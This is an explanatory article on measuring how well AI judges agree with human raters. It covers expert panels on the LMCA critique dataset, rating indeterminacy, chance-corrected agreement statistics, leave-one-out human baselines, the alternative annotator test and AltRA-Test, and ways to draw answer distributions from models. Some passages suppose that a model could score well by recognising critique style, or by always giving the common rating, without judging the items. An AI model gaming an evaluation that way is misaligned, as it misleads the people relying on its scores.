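To find out how much experts agree, the team randomly chose 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23, without seeing each other's scores. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were supposed to change a rating only because of a point about the argument itself, not because others disagreed.

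The raters' initial scores were 0.081 to 0.127 from the average of everyone's final scores, as measured by the custom loss. Their final scores, given after the discussion, were 0.058 to 0.069 from that average, and GPT-5's scores were 0.169 from it. The comparison somewhat favours the raters, because the average includes each rater's own final scores. With four to six raters, excluding a rater's own scores from the average would raise the final distances by very roughly a fifth to a third, but they would still be well below GPT-5's.

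Much of the raters' original disagreement seems to have been oversight, which suggests that they did not come to agree simply because eight hours of meetings made them conform. Before seeing anyone else's scores, Emery Cooper, the main rater, rechecked nearly all of the critiques and corrected some ratings. That alone reduced Cooper's distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077, which is most of the total improvement. Cooper could consult AI judges' ratings while rechecking but felt that they added little.

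Raters who initially disagreed widely had usually understood the text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a critique. Some large gaps in correctness ratings arose because raters guessed badly at the share of true claims, and these were easy to fix. In the great majority of cases, all the raters ended up within 0.3 of each other. The project hoped that raters could agree on a critique's strength even when they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true, and this happened closely for one critique, though that is only a single case.

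Three large disagreements remained. In one, raters still found each other's reading of the text implausible. Another was over a critique that uses a thought experiment about two people without legs, one born that way and one whose legs the government removed at birth. According to the critique, it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Three raters gave the critique between 0.70 and 0.78 overall, and the fourth gave it 0.35, because they differed in how intuitive they found the example.

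The last was about a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters disagreed about whether anyone making such a proposal would already have taken that into account. Their overall scores were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. The average of 0.42 makes the critique look mediocre, although one rater thought it was good and another thought it was nearly worthless.

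### Whose best answer?

LMCA has grown since that test. By August 2026, it contained 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026). There are only 679 more ratings than critiques, so at least 782 critiques, more than half, have only one rater. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. The project aims at the best answer, but for most critiques it has to use one competent rater's judgment instead.

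The panel is also small and probably like-minded. Six people did all the ratings in the original version, and four of them co-wrote the paper. The paper reports that conflicting intuitions caused far less disagreement than conflicting readings of a text, and acknowledges that other raters might have given different results. A group of theologians or trade unionists might well disagree more often about what is intuitive. The test is good evidence that these experts can apply a rubric consistently, but weaker evidence that other experts would give the same ratings.

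The public leaderboard now uses a simpler score than the paper did. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100, so it measures agreement with the mean. It no longer rewards middling answers, because moving all ratings towards the middle in the same proportion doesn't change the correlation. But easy items become a problem again. In LMCA, critiques written by AI models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the team wrote are nearly always strong, so a model could gain points by recognising the style.

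Cooper and colleagues estimate that even the best possible ratings would score only about 85, because the human ratings contain noise. Suppose each human rating is the best rating plus an unrelated error. A correlation of 0.85 then means that 0.85², or 72%, of the variance in human ratings reflects real differences between critiques, and 28% is error. The estimate depends on treating disagreement between experts as noise. If some of that disagreement is reasonable, as in the thought experiment about legs, then no single rating is best, and 85 can't be read simply as a limit set by noise.

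Models haven't reached that limit. As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the Conceptual Reasoning Index with 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and tests of logical consistency and decision theory make up the rest. The top scores on LMCA were also well below its ceiling, although Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start approaching it around August 2027. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how the team also fine-tuned a model to judge such arguments.

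### When several ratings are right

LMCA treats a rater's number as an attempt to give the right one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many items have no single right rating. If a comment lacks context or the guidelines define toxicity loosely, a careful rater may regard both "toxic" and "not toxic" as correct. The paper calls this *rating indeterminacy*. Unlike ordinary disagreement, it can occur with only one rater.

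Most rating tasks hide it by using *forced choice*, in which raters must pick one answer. The alternative is to let them select every answer that could reasonably apply, which Guerdan and colleagues call a *response set*. Suppose 100 people judge two comments, and those who find both labels reasonable split evenly when they have to choose:

| | Comment X | Comment Y |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 50 | 65 |
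| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 20 | 35 |
| Both are reasonable | 30 | 0 |
| Choose "toxic" under forced choice | 65 | 65 |
| Select "toxic" when they can select both | 80 | 65 |

The two comments look identical under forced choice. But a website that removes anything at least 75% of people could reasonably call toxic should remove X and keep Y. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal the response sets unless the task is *fully specified*, meaning that raters have an option for every combination of reasonable answers. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option is enough if the instructions reserve it for cases where both answers are reasonable.

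Forced choice can also make the wrong AI judge look best. For example, people might consider both labels reasonable for a set of borderline comments but choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one, giving the writer the benefit of the doubt. A strict judge also accepts both labels but picks "toxic" when forced to choose. A lenient judge accepts only "not toxic". Under forced choice, the lenient judge matches people on every comment and the strict judge on none. If people and judges can select both labels, the strict judge gives the same answers as people, and the lenient judge misses the toxic reading.

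Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, asking each model ten times per item in both the forced-choice and response-set formats. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Mistral Small ranked first when the researchers compared response sets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions to allow or suppress a comment were 30% less consistent with the human ones. In a task on the fluency of summaries, choosing a judge by one forced-choice measure added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent texts. In other cases, such as one of the language inference datasets, the same judge came first either way.

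The 30% figure is based on simulated human response sets, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers assumed some probability that a person who chose the negative answer, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one, and then varied it. They took the range from the AI models, whose own probabilities varied widely, from 0.1 to 0.53 in the fluency task. The experiment therefore shows how much damage forced choice could do if people resemble the models in this respect, but not how often people actually see two answers as correct.

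Keeping the whole distribution of forced choices helps, but only to a point. The best such measure picked judges nearly as well as response sets did until the assumed probability reached about 0.2 or 0.3, and did worse after that. At those higher probabilities, the ratings themselves lacked the necessary information, so no formula could recover it. But with both kinds of answer for just 100 items, the researchers could estimate how people turn response sets into forced choices, and select judges almost as well as with complete data.

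The two views are closer than they seem. LMCA's rule for ambiguous texts is meant to specify the task fully, and some of the team's disagreements arose where the rubric had no clear rule. In one example, the position compares choosing a deaf embryo with deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act can only be wrong if it harms a particular person, which many people find plausible at first but which has well-known problems. Raters could reasonably judge the critique on its own or take those problems into account, but these are different questions, and averaging the two sets of ratings would answer neither.

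Averaging is justified when there is a best answer and people disagree less after checking their work. When they still disagree after careful checking, or when the question is what a population thinks, researchers should keep the answers separate. A researcher can't always tell in advance which situation applies, so it is safer to keep the individual ratings and average them later if necessary.

### Collecting the ratings

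Researchers first need to choose the population of raters. They decide what makes a rater competent if the target is the best answer, or whose opinions count if the target is the spread, in which case they also draw a sample of those people. Ying and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Such a sample is convenient, but it includes only people who sign up for paid studies, and a claim about "humans" should allow for that.

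A small trial run is the easiest way to find gaps in the instructions. If raters disagree because some considered background knowledge and others didn't, adding a sentence to the guidelines may solve the problem. Researchers should also record which version of the guidelines each rater used. Cooper had rated many of the 52 test critiques under earlier versions of the rubric, which may account for some of the initial differences.

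Raters should not see each other's answers or know whether a person or a model wrote the item. The LMCA team showed raters the sources at first, then hid them because knowing the source could influence the ratings. Even then, raters could often recognise AI writing.

The answer format should let people express doubt. When Ying and colleagues replaced multiple choice with sliders, 58% of the ratings fell between 20 and 80 on a scale of 1 to 100, although nearly all of the official labels were at one end or the other. If 60 people choose yes and 40 choose no, they may all lean only slightly, or both groups may be certain. A slider can distinguish these cases. If the task has a few fixed options instead, collecting ratings for about 100 items in both forced-choice and select-all formats would supply the extra data that Guerdan and colleagues recommend. Select-all ratings may cost more per item,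 because choosing every reasonable answer takes more thought.

Every rating needs a code for the person who gave it. Items 3 and 4 of the invented dataset each have ten 1s and ten 5s, and without the codes nobody could discover that the people who answered 1 to one item answered 5 to the other. The codes don't have to reveal anyone's name.

The raters also need items in common. Suppose only camp A had judged item 3 and only camp B had judged item 4. Both items would have received ten 1s, and a researcher would conclude that everyone agreed. If it costs too much for everybody to rate everything, researchers can give all raters a shared set and assign the remaining items at random. The shared set should come first or be mixed in early, in case people drop out. In the LMCA test, one rater stopped after 23 critiques, so a comparison of all six people could use only those. The number of raters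 each item needs depends on how precisely researchers want to measure the spread.

Some items should come up twice, far enough apart that raters won't remember their answers. If a rater's slips on the two occasions are independent and equally large, the difference between the two answers has twice the variance of a single slip. So

slip variance = average of (first answer − second answer)² / 2

Suppose all twenty raters judge item 5 again, and eight of them move by one point while the rest repeat their answers. The average squared difference is 8 / 20 = 0.4, and half of that, 0.2, is the slip variance. The variance among the raters on item 5 was 0.4, so about half of it could be inconsistency within individuals. If nobody changes an answer on item 3, slips explain none of its variance of 4. But a changed answer can also come from an ambiguous item, and the select-all format can help identify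 such cases.

It is also useful to collect a short written reason for each rating, at least for the shared items, because people can agree for different reasons. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of early astronomers who disagreed about whether the Earth or the Sun was at the centre of the universe but made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky. Comparing only their predictions would have revealed little disagreement. Similarly, two raters who agree on the current items may disagree on later ones, and a model that matches both raters now may then match only one.

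If the raters discuss their answers, the file should keep their original ratings alongside the revised ones. The LMCA team does this by adding a new rating, with a comment on what changed the rater's mind. The revised ratings are usually better evidence for a best answer, because the raters have had a chance to notice what they missed. The original ratings are better for estimating the spread of answers in a population, because most of its members haven't discussed the question at length. They are also the only independent ratings, since raters who have persuaded each other no longer provide separate opinions.

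## Setting the human baseline

An AI judge's agreement score means little without a human score measured the same way. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) replaced one person's ratings in panels of three with an AI judge's and measured how well the mixed panels agreed. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, agreement was 0.61 on both a dataset of news summaries and a dataset called Loneliness. All-human panels had scored 0.60 on the summaries and 0.90 on Loneliness, so replacing a person with the judge barely changed agreement on the first dataset but greatly reduced it on the second.

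The *human baseline* is how well people score on the same metric when their judgments replace the model's. Several common ways of calculating it overstate or understate how well people do.

### Agreement beyond chance

*Percent agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how common each answer is. Suppose two raters label two sets of 100 comments as toxic or not toxic. Each rater calls 50 comments toxic in the balanced set and 10 in the lopsided set.

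| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "toxic" | 45 | 5 |
| Both say "not toxic" | 45 | 85 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

*Cohen's kappa* is the chance-corrected score from the first section, applied to two raters. In the lopsided set, two people who picked labels at random in those proportions would both say "toxic" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and "not toxic" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A judge that labeled every comment "not toxic" would match either rater on 90% of this set, but its kappa would be 0.

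Norman (2026) tested 21 AI judges and found that kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than percent agreement on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people and models compare chatbot conversations.

The correction can also mislead when nearly all the answers really are the same. Elangovan and colleagues looked at 26 unanimous human judgments comparing two chatbots. People preferred the same chatbot in 24 of them, and Claude 3 Sonnet preferred it in all 26. The model therefore matched people 92% of the time, yet its chance-corrected agreement was −0.02. Randolph's kappa, which treats every label as equally likely by chance, was 0.85. Elangovan and colleagues consider it the better measure when the only question is which chatbot wins and the result is this one-sided.

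Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time. *Krippendorff's alpha* handles any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can count a 1 against a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 1 against a 2:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn from the whole dataset. With squared differences, the panel in the invented dataset has an alpha of 0.31. Alpha is 0.83 on items 1, 2 and 5 alone, and −0.03 on the two split items. The second value is about what random guessing would produce, although each camp is unanimous on both items. A low alpha alone therefore doesn't show whether raters were careless or split into perfectly consistent camps.

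The *intraclass correlation* is for numerical ratings. It divides their variance into differences between items (σ²ᵢ), differences in how strict the raters are overall (σ²ᵣ), and everything else (σ²ₑ). For one rater,

ICC = σ²ᵢ / (σ²ᵢ + σ²ᵣ + σ²ₑ)

For the average of k raters, the last two terms are divided by k. This version, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one rater always scores a point higher than another.

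High reliability within a group doesn't guarantee agreement with anyone outside it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Both the students' average and the models' average were highly reliable on every scale, but the two averages agreed less well with each other. Agreement between them was highest on the 0 to 5 scale and lowest on the 0 to 10 scale.

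### One person against an average

The most common unfair comparison is between how well a model agrees with the panel's average and how well one person agrees with another. An average is easier to match than one person's judgments, sometimes much easier.

Suppose each rating is a consensus value plus unrelated noise, and any two raters correlate at 0.3. Then 30% of the variance in one person's ratings comes from the consensus and 70% is noise. Averaging k people leaves the consensus alone and divides the noise by k, so the reliability of the average is

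0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 / k)

For ten people, this is 0.3 / 0.37 = 0.81. A model that perfectly predicts the consensus correlates with the ten-person average at √0.81 = 0.90. A person outside the panel correlates with the consensus at √0.3 = 0.55, and so with the average at 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.49.

| | Correlation with one other person | Correlation with a ten-person average |
|---|---|---|
| One person from outside the panel | 0.30 | 0.49 |
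| Average of three people from outside | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Perfect predictor of the consensus | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Comparisons within a column are fair, but comparing the model's figure from the right-hand column with the person's from the left is a mistake. A model as noisy as a person would then score 0.49 against a human baseline of 0.30. Even a model that correlated with the consensus at only 0.33, far below a person's 0.55, would appear to match a person. The study of scientific laws described in the first section makes this mistake easy, because it reports AI judges' agreement with the merged labels of five experts alongside the agreement between pairs of experts.

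A model that beats a person in the fair comparison may still only be less noisy than that person. The averaged judgments of three ordinary people score 0.68, compared with 0.49 for one person, but that doesn't make the three people superhuman.

All of this treats disagreement as noise around a single consensus, as does the estimated ceiling for LMCA. When the panel is split into camps, the "perfect predictor of the consensus" is the midpoint model.

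### Leaving one rater out

The usual remedy is to remove one rater, build the target from everyone else's ratings, and score both the removed rater and the model against that target on the same items. The researcher repeats this for each rater. With ten raters whose ratings correlate with each other at 0.3, a rater's correlation with the target would average 0.49, and a perfect predictor of the consensus would average 0.89.

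Leaving a rater's own answers in the panel average inflates the human score, because the rater is then partly compared with themselves. In the same example, a panel member's ratings correlate at 0.61 with such an average. With a panel of three, the correlation rises to 0.73, while an outsider's would be only 0.41.

Majority votes have the same problem. If three people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, all three match a quarter of the time, and otherwise two of the three are in the majority. Each person therefore agrees with the majority 1/4 + (3/4 × 2/3) = 75% of the time, while a fourth person tossing a coin would agree with it 50% of the time.

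In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) report a human baseline from panels of three listeners who chose the better of two speech recordings. A randomly picked listener agreed with the panel's majority 85.8% of the time. The researchers call this a reference for how reliable the labels are, not an upper limit for models. The 85.8% figure is also consistent with two listeners agreeing only about 72% of the time, because when a panel splits 2–1, one of the three listeners disagrees with the majority but two of the three pairs of listeners disagree with each other.

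One of their trained judges matched the majority on 73.8% of comparisons. The right baseline for that score is how often an outside listener matches a three-person majority. That rate probably lies between 72%, which would make the judge look fine, and 85.8%, which would make it look poor. The researchers could estimate it from a further 30 comparisons that all 20 listeners in the project judged.

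Leaving a rater out can also be unfair to people when the vote is close. On item 3 of the invented dataset, removing someone from camp A leaves nine 1s and ten 5s, so the majority becomes 5 and the removed rater is marked wrong. The same happens to members of camp B, so all twenty raters score 0% on the split items. Scoring each rater by the share of remaining raters they match avoids this problem and gives everyone 9 of 19, or 47%, on those items.

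### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-out comparison into a yes-or-no decision about whether a model can replace human raters. The test needs at least three people, because with only two it would merely show which of them the model resembles more. They should all rate the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them and never fewer than 30 for the standard version. It works as follows:

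1. Remove rater j. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters whose label matches the model's, and the share whose label matches rater j's. For numerical ratings, use the typical distance from the remaining raters instead (the square root of the average squared difference).
2. Let ρᵐ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as rater j, and ρʰ the share on which rater j does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
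3. Test the null hypothesis ρᵐ ≤ ρʰ − ε against the alternative ρᵐ > ρʰ − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat for every rater, and correct for the number of tests so that, on average, no more than 5% of the rejected hypotheses are false rejections.
5. Calculate the *winning rate*, the share of raters for whom the null hypothesis is rejected. The model passes if it is at least 0.5.

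For example, suppose that over 100 items the model does better than a rater on 15, the rater does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Then ρᵐ = 0.80 and ρʰ = 0.85, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.059. With ε = 0.2, the test statistic is (0.05 − 0.2) / 0.059 = −2.5, which gives a p-value below 0.01, so the model counts as beating this rater. With ε = 0.1, the statistic is −0.8, which is too weak for the model to count as beating the rater.

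The model in this example did slightly worse than the person and still won. The test allows this deliberately, because a small loss may be worth accepting to save an expert's time. A pass therefore means that the model is good enough to justify that trade-off, not that it is as good as a person. Many results also depend on the size of the allowance, ε. In the original experiments, with models from 2024, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05.

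Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test gives the majority label or, for numerical ratings, the mean. This judge does at least as well as every rater on every item. On item 3, the midpoint model is 2 points from everybody, while a removed rater is typically 2.9 points from the rest, so the model wins every comparison even though nobody chose its answer. The test rewards a good summary of the panel, which is what a developer needs when each item has one best answer, but passing it isn't evidence that the model judges as any person does.

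A model can also pass the test while ignoring the items. In one dataset, raters scored summaries for consistency with the original articles, and 89% of the majority scores were 5 out of 5. A small Mistral model that also gave mostly 5s did at least as well as a rater 87% of the time and passed, while the other models did so only about 45% of the time. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would pass too, and they propose giving more weight to items with rarer majority labels. They also warn that a researcher could make a model pass by comparing it with weak raters, so anyone reporting the result should include how well the raters agreed with each other.

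### "Human-like" and "super-consistent" judges

A model can also stand out by agreeing with people more than people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify such models among 54 AI judges. The models and three human experts compared the same 1,994 answers with reference answers and scored each one as wrong, partly right or right.

A model first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the experts' average score, and 36 did. Since a judge can correlate well while being consistently too harsh, the researchers then calculated its kappa with each expert separately and averaged the three values. They compared the result with the kappas between the experts:

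z = (model's average kappa − average kappa between experts) / standard deviation of the kappas between experts

A model counted as "human-like" if its z was between −1 and 1, and as "super-consistent" if its z was above 1. Of the 54 models, 27 passed, 23 as human-like and 4 as super-consistent. Nine others had a high enough correlation but a z below −1, including GPT-4o, which had a correlation of 0.82 and a kappa of 0.73.

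This is a fairer comparison than the one with the panel's average, because both people and models are compared with one expert at a time. But three experts make only three pairs, so the standard deviation comes from three numbers. Judging by the published scores, it was only about 0.02 or 0.03. The super-consistent models had kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, compared with 0.801 between experts over the whole dataset. GPT-4.5 counted as human-like at 0.806, while a model with 0.804 counted as super-consistent. This could happen because the researchers recalculated the human average for each model. Moving the cut-off from 1 to 1.5 would have made all four super-consistent models human-like.

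Han and colleagues offer two explanations for super-consistency. The models may make fewer slips than a person, or they may follow the usual view and miss subtleties that divide the experts. They acknowledge that the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. If kappa behaved like a correlation, a perfect predictor of the consensus would score about √0.80 = 0.89 against individual experts who agree with each other at 0.80. The four models scored far below that, so the term "super-consistent" overstates a very small lead.

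### Sorting items by how certain people are

In the second section, Claude 3 Sonnet did better than people on disputed items and worse on unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern on other datasets when they sorted items by how many raters gave the same answer. On SNLI, another natural language inference dataset, Sonnet gave a different label on 20% of the items where all five people agreed. When Mistral Large 2 scored the coherence of summaries, its alpha with the median human score was 0.55 on the most disputed items, where people's alpha with each other was only 0.19. On the items where all three experts agreed, the model's alpha was 0.35.

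As the second section noted, people score perfectly on unanimous items because the researchers selected items on which everyone agreed. But Elangovan and colleagues showed in a simulation that when enough items are disputed, even a random labeller can appear to outperform people.

A fairer version would sort items by four raters' answers and keep the fifth rater for the comparison. The published figures allow a rough estimate. On SNLI, all five people agreed on 55% of items, and exactly four agreed on another 28%. If one rater is left out at random, the other four are unanimous on 55 + 28 / 5 = 60.6% of items, and the fifth agrees with them on 55 / 60.6 = 91% of those. Sonnet agrees on about 80%. On the dataset from the second section, the figures are 92% for a person and 88% for the model.

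So Sonnet did worse than a person on clear cases, by about 11 and 4 percentage points. Assuming a perfect human score would have put the gaps at 20 and 11. Sorting is still worth doing because a model's errors on clear cases are often systematic. A tired rater probably won't slip on the same item again, but a model may repeat its mistake every time, and coefficients designed for human carelessness don't distinguish these two kinds of error. For questions of taste or perception, where no single label is right, Elangovan and colleagues also propose measuring the distance between the human and model distributions.

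### Passing by agreeing with one camp

None of these tests reliably detects a model that sides with one group. Suppose twenty raters split into the same two groups, of twelve and eight, on every item, and a model always gives the larger group's answer. In the alternative annotator test, the model ties with each of the twelve. When one of the eight is left out, the model matches twelve of the remaining raters and the person matches seven. With enough items, the model beats all twenty people, by the widest margin against the eight it never agrees with. A model that always gave the smaller group's answer would beat only the eight people in that group, so it would have a winning rate of 0.4 and fail the test.

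A model that matches only one camp of experts can also pass *Judge's Verdict*. For example, two experts might always agree while a third gives unrelated answers, and the model might copy the first two. If the three experts' scores are equally spread out, the model's correlation with their average score is 0.89, which is high enough to pass the first step. The model's kappas with the experts are 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.67. The kappas between pairs of experts are 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47. The model's z-score is therefore 0.71, which counts as human-like.

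*AltRA-Test*, by Omar and colleagues, is a successor to the alternative annotator test, and it doesn't need the same people to rate every item. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human ratings each, replaces one rating per item with the model's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The model passes if there is good evidence that the replacement lowers alpha by less than 10% of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the human alpha. If the human alpha is 0.60, for instance, the drop must be smaller than 0.04. About 100 items are often enough. The researchers advise against using the test when the human alpha is below 0.2, and below 0.1 even a model that answers at random can pass.

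In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of raters, models that followed the larger group usually passed the test. The researchers then ran the test on real ratings of how safe chatbot conversations were, from people in 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. When they tested each group separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed the test for Latinx raters.

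The failures justify a closer look, but they don't prove that these models are biased against that group's views. Human alpha on the whole dataset was only 0.20, the lowest level at which the researchers recommend the test, and a model that must pass 13 tests is more likely to fail at least one by chance. Separate tests also require knowing the groups in advance, and camps like those among the physicists in the second section don't match obvious groups.

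Omar and colleagues suggest another version of the test for when the groups are unknown, though they have tried it only in simulations. This version also fails a model if it makes the panel agree too much. That should catch many models that follow a majority camp, since replacing dissenting answers with the majority's raises agreement. No comparison with human ratings can reveal a mistake that the model shares with the raters. *AltRA-Test* also uses only one answer per item from the model, so it can't show whether the model's answers vary as people's do.

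## Getting a distribution of answers from a model

A model's response distribution depends on how researchers obtain it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% for A and 30% for B, which was easy because the numbers were in the instructions. But a researcher comparing this model with a panel that splits 70 to 30 would find a perfect match by asking for the distribution and a poor match by collecting repeated answers.

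Researchers commonly use five methods, which measure different things:

| Method | Procedure | What the spread represents | Calls per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Ask the same question many times and count the answers | Variation in the model's own answers | Hundreds |
| Answer-token probabilities | Read off the probability of each possible answer | The same variation, without sampling error | One |
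| Personas | Ask the model to answer as many different people | Differences the model produces between descriptions of people | One per persona |
| Panel of models | Ask several models and count the answers | Differences between models | One per model |
| Stated estimate | Ask what share of people would give each answer | An estimate of how people differ | One |

### Repeated sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to a set of probabilities. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. For repeated sampling, researchers set the temperature above zero, ask the same question in many separate conversations, and count how often each answer appears.

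The counts contain sampling error. If the model gives an answer with probability p, the standard error of its share after n calls is √(p(1 − p) / n). When p is 50%, this is 5 percentage points with 100 calls and 2.2 with 500. Rare answers need more calls. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which had 300 airports as possible answers, says a single distribution requires thousands of calls.

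A more serious problem is that the model may hardly vary at all. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. They also asked for half 1s and half 5s, the same split as the invented panel's on item 3, and got a 1 every time. The model avoided 2, 3 and 4 as instructed, but on this item it behaved like the one-camp model.

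Raising the temperature doesn't solve this. A model computes a score for each option, and at temperature T the natural logarithm of the odds between two options is the gap between their scores divided by T. Odds of 70 to 30 have a logarithm of 0.85. On some tasks the gap was more than 14, so reaching 70 to 30 would take a temperature of roughly 14 / 0.85, or 17. The highest setting available was 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1.

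### Probabilities of answer tokens

With some models, researchers can read token probabilities directly. They label the options A, B, C and so on, look up each letter's probability as the next token, and divide it by the sum of the probabilities for all the letters. If A has a probability of 0.60, B has 0.20 and the rest belongs to irrelevant tokens, the distribution is 75% A and 25% B. One call gives the distribution that repeated sampling at a temperature of 1 would approach over many calls.

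The method takes little compute, but it is often unavailable. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) notes that many leading models restrict or withhold these probabilities, and some providers reveal them only for the few most likely tokens. Answers longer than one token also need a separate calculation for each candidate, which for the 300 airports would have meant running the model 300 to 900 times. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probabilities apply only to answers that follow that particular reasoning.

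Token probabilities tend to pile up on one option, as repeated samples do, because the samples are drawn from them. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared three open models with answers from 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. Entropy, which is higher when answers are more evenly spread, averaged 0.77 for people and between 0.17 and 0.51 for the models' token probabilities.

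### Personas

Another way to get variation is to have the model play many different people, as Pizzochero and Dellaferrera did with physicists. Each persona needs its own call for each item, so a large study requires many calls.

If each persona gives nearly the same answer every time, the spread of answers has to come from differences between personas. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and political party, and 100 opinion questions from Santurkar and colleagues' dataset. In a smaller test, they asked the same persona the same question 50 times, and for 57% of the persona-question pairs the answer never changed. Real people with the same six characteristics still disagree with one another, so the pooled answers were too uniform. Their average total variation distance from the survey results was 0.46, which means that, on average, 46%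 of the answers would have to move to a different option to match. The mismatch remained when the personas copied the characteristics of actual respondents.

When personas do differ, they can differ too much or in the wrong direction. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to say, as Democrats, how likely they were to read various books. The simulated Democrats answered "very unlikely" 13% of the time, compared with 33% for real Democrats. The models seem to have exaggerated a stereotype of Democrats as keen readers. Showing the models how Democrats had answered five similar questions greatly reduced the error.

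Jang and colleagues found that shuffling the options and rewording the question between calls brought the pooled answers 21% closer to the survey results. Some of the added spread may have little to do with differences among people, though, because an earlier study they cite found that reordering the options tends to push a model's answers towards an even split.

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a variant in which each persona gives a probability for every option and the researchers average these across personas. This allows for disagreement among people who fit the same description, but it means the method relies partly on the model's stated estimates.

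### Panels of different models

If one model gives nearly the same answer every time, asking several models might produce more variety. This requires one call per model, and the share of models that choose each answer becomes the distribution. However, models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on natural language inference. The 1,000 test items came from one of the sets for which Nie and colleagues had collected 100 human labels per item. Kohli counted a model as wrong when its answer differed from the human majority's, then calculated the correlation between each pair of models' errors. The average correlation was 0.391.

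That figure can be converted into a number of independent votes. If k votes are equally noisy and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k times the variance of one vote. For n independent votes, it is 1 / n times the variance of one vote. Setting the two equal gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For the nine models, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise the result above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent voters with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one item, on average. The panel's majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

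Human votes aren't fully independent by this measure either, because some items lead many people away from the majority answer. Ten human labels drawn at random for each item were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes on this dataset, and 4.8 and 4.0 on two others, which is still about twice as many as the models provided.

It is questionable to call an answer wrong when people are divided, so Kohli also compared the panel's whole distribution of answers with the human one. The total variation distance between them was 0.19 on the third of the items where people agreed most and 0.35 on the third where they agreed least. Some distance is expected with a panel of nine, since even nine randomly chosen people would miss an even two-way split by 0.14 on average. But the panel did considerably worse than that on the items where people agreed least, which is where the distribution matters most.

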